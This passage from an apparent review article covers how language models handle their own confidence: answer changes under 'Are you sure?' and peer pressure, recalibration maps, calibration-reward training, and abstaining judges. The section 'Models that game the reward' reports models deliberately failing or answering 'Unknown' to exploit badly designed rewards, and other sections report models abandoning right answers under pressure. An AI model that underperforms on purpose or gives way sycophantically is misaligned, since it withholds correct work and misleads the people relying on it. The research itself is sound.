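|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | −1.2 points |

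Qwen3-4B gained nothing from the objection when its replies were short, but corrected more than three times as many wrong answers when they were long. Only the 5.7-point gain is statistically significant. Lee concludes that short replies mainly hide self-correction.

The objection may account for little of the improvement. Lee recorded the first answer before the model had written any reasoning, so the model could first reason in writing in its long reply. A control like Huang and Zhang's, with the same room to write but no objection, would measure the effect of the extra reasoning alone.

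Reconsidering an answer helps less when the question depends on recalling a fact. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two very small models on their answers to trivia questions. The models replaced about 42% of their right answers with wrong ones and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, such a challenge would raise accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were right.

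Pushback can mislead a model more when several objectors agree. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four older open models the answers of six invented peers. The models abandoned 16% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 63% when all six were wrong. Six correct peers had a smaller effect. The models corrected 33% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and 52% when all six were right. Qu and colleagues point out that the peers gave no reasons and that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

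The comparison is also uneven. In the divided group, three of the six peers already supported the right answer, and the other three each chose a different wrong one, so getting all six to agree on a wrong answer is a bigger change than getting them to agree on the right one. The models also varied greatly. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group more than 95% of the time, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma 2 9B rarely changed its answer in either case.

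Asking only "Are you sure?" now seems to have little effect on leading models. In a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, challenges of this kind changed 46% of answers on average across ten models. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, asking only "Are you sure?" raised the share of answers that changed by less than 3 percentage points on average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and only the second excludes changes due to noise.

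In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that naming a rival answer in an objection made three small open models adopt that answer 14 to 49 percentage points more often, depending on the model and the task. They kept the rest of the objection the same.

When a user asks a model "Are you sure?", its response tells the user little about which answer is right. The model may stand by its answer because it is already committed to it, or abandon it because the question sounds like disagreement. In Kim and Khashabi's averages for the challenge "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", half of the first answers were right. About 62% of the answers the model kept were right, and when it switched to the user's answer, that answer was right about 60% of the time.

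A user who wants a second opinion can ask the original question again in a new conversation, where the model sees neither its first answer nor an objection. If two answers are in dispute, the user can present both there without saying who gave which, and try both orders. If the conversation has to continue, the user can ask the model to redo the calculation instead of asking whether it is sure, because a calculation can be checked.

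## What recalibration and training can repair

A new prompt can lower a model's confidence, for instance by presenting the answer as the user's or asking the model to look for bugs. Steering the model's activations can do the same. As more general remedies, developers can correct the confidence figures afterwards or train the model to state better ones. Both use questions with known answers.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

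In post-hoc recalibration, a researcher takes answers marked right or wrong, fits a function from the model's confidence to its accuracy, and uses that function to adjust the model's confidence in new answers. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies several standard versions of this method and notes that they change the confidence but not the answers.

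Two of the versions work with log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is the confidence. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T. Platt scaling multiplies them by a number a and adds a number b:

temperature scaling: corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

Platt scaling: corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds to 1.47, or 81%. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1 instead gives log-odds of 0.47, or 62%. The table applies both maps, with these invented settings, to other values.

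| Stated confidence | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 31% |
| 80% | 67% | 42% |
| 95% | 81% | 62% |
| 99% | 91% | 79% |

Temperature scaling can't move a single confidence figure across 50%, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive number leaves them positive. If a model always states more than 50% and gets 30% of its answers right, its ECE will stay above 0.20 at any temperature. Platt scaling avoids this limit by also adding a constant, b, to the log-odds.

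Isotonic regression maps confidence to accuracy using the best-fitting step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula for its shape. Suppose equal numbers of answers at 70%, 80% and 90% confidence turn out to be right 50%, 44% and 75% of the time. Accuracy falls between the first two groups, so the method merges them and maps both to their average, 47%, while mapping 90% to 75%.

### The order of the answers stays the same

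Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive a) are strictly increasing maps, so they preserve the order of confidences, including ties. AUROC depends only on how the confidences of right answers compare with those of wrong ones, so it can't change. In the table, an answer at 95% stays ahead of one at 80% under both maps, whichever is right.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that someone who accepts only answers above a confidence cut-off can reach exactly the same combinations of answers accepted and errors made before and after the correction. The correction makes the cut-off more meaningful, because "80%" now corresponds to about 80% accuracy.

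Shen tested eleven open models on two sets of questions, one about school science and one about common misconceptions, and used 200 labelled questions from each to fit the maps. Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and test. The table shows four of them.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.52 |
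| Gemma 3 12B, science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, misconceptions | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.58 |

Platt scaling almost eliminated the miscalibration of Gemma 3 1B. But the model's AUROC was 0.52, which is near chance, so its corrected confidence is probably about 26% for nearly every answer. That helps a user decide whether to keep using the model, but not which of its answers to trust.

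Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it can merge confidence levels, which creates ties. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct levels to about five, leaving fewer possible cut-offs.

### Maps that fail on new questions

The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions, which leaves a stated 95% almost unchanged, and 8.94 on the misconception questions, which lowers it to 58%. A temperature fitted on the science questions would therefore have corrected almost nothing on the misconception questions.

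This is because the models' median confidence was between 80% and 100% in every combination, regardless of how many answers were right. When confidence barely varies, a recalibration map can do little more than replace it with the accuracy on the labelled questions, which depends on how hard those questions were.

A few labelled answers can be enough to recalibrate a model on questions of the same kind. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, recalibrated the token probabilities of five open models on three sets of mathematics problems. Isotonic regression often worked with only 50 labelled answers. Results were uneven when a recalibration fitted on one dataset or model was applied to another, and transfer that worked well in one direction often worked badly in the other.

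### A reward for accurate confidence

Only a change in how the model assigns confidence can improve how its answers rank by confidence, and training is one way to make that change. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded right answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence c after its answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

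reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it gives Canberra a 60% chance and Sydney 30%, and states those chances as its confidence, it earns 0.36 on average for answering Canberra and 0.09 for answering Sydney. Answering Canberra with 100% confidence would earn only 0.20 on average.

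Without the reward for correctness, a model could avoid any Brier penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. A log penalty has the same weakness even when the model also earns 1 for a right answer. The table gives the expected reward when the model states its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus log penalty |
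|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a model that gives a surely wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. A model therefore scores better by failing deliberately unless its chance of being right is above about 65%.

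Damani and colleagues prove that a reward avoids this problem only if, at every stated confidence, it is at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the Brier version gives 0.19 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one, while the log version gives −1.30 for a right answer and −0.11 for a wrong one. The log penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed reward for correctness can offset it at every confidence level.

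### What the training changed

Damani and colleagues trained some copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and others on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with reinforcement learning for correctness alone, on tests both similar to and different from the training tasks.

| Training and test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
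|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | Base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, same kind of task | Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
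| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, five other tests | Base model | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly reduced ECE on the training tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. It also raised AUROC, which a strictly increasing map cannot change. The improvement carried over to other tests, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 still means that confidence differed from accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average.

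Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from correcting the general level of confidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 with correctness-only training to 0.21 with RLCR. The correctness-only model was right 63% of the time, and giving all its answers a confidence of 63% would have lowered its score to 0.23.

The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. To test whether the analysis alone explained the results, the researchers asked the correctness-only model to write one too. This lowered that model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, so the reward accounted for most of the improvement.

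A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, but it required running two large models. Outside the training task, its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger drop for a similar external estimator. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC fell from 0.83 on mathematics, where they had trained it, to 0.57 on other tasks.

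### Models that game the reward

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to fail on purpose when doing so raises their expected reward, a behaviour they call confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards, including one with a doubled Brier penalty, under which failing on purpose gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed.

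| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results match the theory closely. The model trained on the Brier penalty alone stopped giving correct answers. With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where giving up would raise the model's reward most. Models sometimes replied "Unknown" and stated zero confidence.

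Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence doesn't mislead the user, but it withholds answers that had a reasonable chance of being right. The doubled penalty and the log penalty both drove accuracy to almost zero on one set of difficult mathematics problems, but neither had much effect on the unmodified HotpotQA questions.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the tests Kalai and colleagues proposed, which penalize wrong answers. When a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, a model that states a confidence of c should answer if t is below c and decline otherwise. Adding up its scores over all values of t, with weight 2(1 − t), gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward, so training with it amounts to grading the model under every possible penalty at once.

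### Accuracy given up for calibration

The proof that RLCR involves no conflict between accuracy and calibration applies to the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach. Lee and Lee compared RLCR with correctness-only training on mathematics for three models.

| Model | Mathematics, correctness only | Mathematics, RLCR | Other tasks, correctness only | Other tasks, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
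| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 59.5% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics for all three models, by 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points, but raised it on other tasks for two of them. Lee and Lee's method has the model state a second confidence score, for its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This recovered most of the accuracy the first and third models lost on mathematics and lowered ECE for all three.

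In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of the Brier penalty and found that this mostly traded accuracy for calibration. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on GPQA, a set of specialist science questions. The model answered 38% correctly and had an ECE of 0.56, which implies an average confidence of about 94%.

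Their alternative rewards a model when a probe of its activations assigns higher confidence to promising points in its reasoning than to unpromising ones. Its average ECE on five mathematics tests was 0.091, against 0.189 for RLCR. But the first figure was measured with a probe and the second from stated confidence. A probe already gave an average ECE of 0.101 before any of this training, so the new reward may account for little of the improvement over RLCR.

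### Reasoning models that rarely state low confidence

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the replies it produces in training. If the model almost never states 30% confidence, it has few chances to learn when doing so would get a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before training, three open reasoning models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Their stated confidence clustered at the same high values whether the answers were right or wrong.

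The clustering persisted when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers report that ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. In their final results, however, average AUROC on mathematics was higher after RLCR, at 0.82 compared with 0.72 for the original model.

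To fix this, they show the model a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They collect 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all its answers is still 60%. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of answers at each target value, using all of the answers to teach confidence but only the right ones to teach reasoning.

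| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The extra step improved ECE and AUROC for all five kinds of confidence training the researchers tried, without lowering average accuracy. All these training studies used open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the methods work on the largest models.

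### Judges that abstain

A judge that compares two responses can also decline when it is unsure. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, developed a way to choose which verdicts to accept so that the error rate stays below a target. The judge first compares responses A and B in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities that A is better:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

The uncertainty score is the entropy of this average, −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]. Suppose a judge gives A 95% when A comes first and 85% when it comes second. The average is 90% and the score is 0.33. If the judge instead gives A 35% when it comes second, the average is 65% and the score is 0.65, near the maximum of 0.69. A judge that mostly favours whichever answer comes first therefore gets a high uncertainty score, even if each verdict was confident.

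The method then uses labelled pairs to choose the highest score at which it will still accept a verdict. For a target error rate of 10%, the errors among the accepted labelled verdicts must satisfy:

errors ≤ 0.10 × accepted verdicts − 1

If the method accepts 200 labelled verdicts, at most 19 may be wrong. The subtracted 1 allows for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong. If no threshold meets the condition, the judge abstains on everything.

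Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges on three collections of human preferences, with 2,000 pairs from each. They used half of the pairs to set the threshold and the other half to test it, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The table gives results for a 10% target.

| Judge | Collection | Errors without abstaining | Errors among accepted verdicts | Verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
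| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 26.9% | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MT-Bench | 24.5% | 9.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 9.9% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chatbot Arena | 19.8% | 9.9% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 12.0% | 9.8% | 98.3% |

The average error rate stayed between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and collection. Weak judges met the target by abstaining more often. At a 5% target, even Llama 3.1 70B accepted only 7.2% of its verdicts on MT-Bench.

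The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new cases and the labelled ones could be shuffled together without changing their statistical pattern. So a threshold set on chatbot replies offers no guarantee for legal appeals. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all accepted cases, and the error rate could be well above 10% on one type of question. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

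Shen applied a stricter standard to single answers, requiring 95% confidence that the true error rate was below the target. With 200 labelled questions per test, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test met this standard for a target of 20%, and none did for a target of 10%.

### Combining judges with labelled cases

Labels can also show how much weight to give each judge in a panel. In an idealised panel whose judges err independently, a judge that is right with probability p should get a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85. The second judge is as informative as the first, because the panel can reverse its verdicts.

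In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues against discarding weak judges. On JudgeBench, before recalibration, the three most accurate of 38 judges picked the right response 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the full panel. After recalibration, the full panel had a better log score than the top five judges (0.016 versus 0.019, where lower is better).

These recalibrated scores are suspiciously good. A verdict that favours the wrong response has a log score of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.016 means at most about 2% of the verdicts were wrong. Recalibration that keeps the order of the cases can change verdicts only by moving the cut-off between the two responses, which would not normally raise accuracy from 74% to 98%. The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges still holds when their reliability is known, but the measured advantage needs an independent check.

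### Disputes without an answer key

For a debate over a carbon tax, nobody can supply the labels that these methods use.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression | The share of answers that are right at each level of confidence |
| RLCR and related training | A mark of right or wrong for every answer in training |
| Fine-tuning on confidence targets | The model's success rate on each question |
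| SCOPE | Similar disputes in which the better side is known |
| Weighted panels of judges | Each judge's record on labelled cases |

Human preferences can replace the missing labels, as in SCOPE's tests. A calibrated 70% then predicts that people will prefer that response 70% of the time. Badshah and colleagues also left out pairs that people had rated as ties, so their error rates are weak evidence about the most evenly balanced cases.

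Developers could instead train or recalibrate a model on questions that have known answers and hope that the result carries over to open disputes. Tests on new kinds of question have given discouraging results for fixed recalibration maps and mixed results for training. Developers also couldn't measure whether the result had carried over, because open disputes have no answer key.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some correction is possible without labels, using a second model that is weaker but better calibrated. If one model gives "yes" an average probability of 90% over a set of questions and the other gives 70%, they can't both be calibrated, since at most one of these figures can match the share of questions whose answer is "yes". The method uses such conflicts to adjust the stronger model's probabilities. It relies on the weaker model being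 better calibrated, which has to be assumed if there are no labels to check it against.

Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders of presentation removes one source of contradiction and needs no labels. A user can also rescale two sides' chances of winning when they add up to more than 100%, so that 80% and 70% become 53% and 47%. The rescaled figures are consistent with each other, but without a record of past outcomes, the user can't tell whether sides given 53% win 53% of the time.
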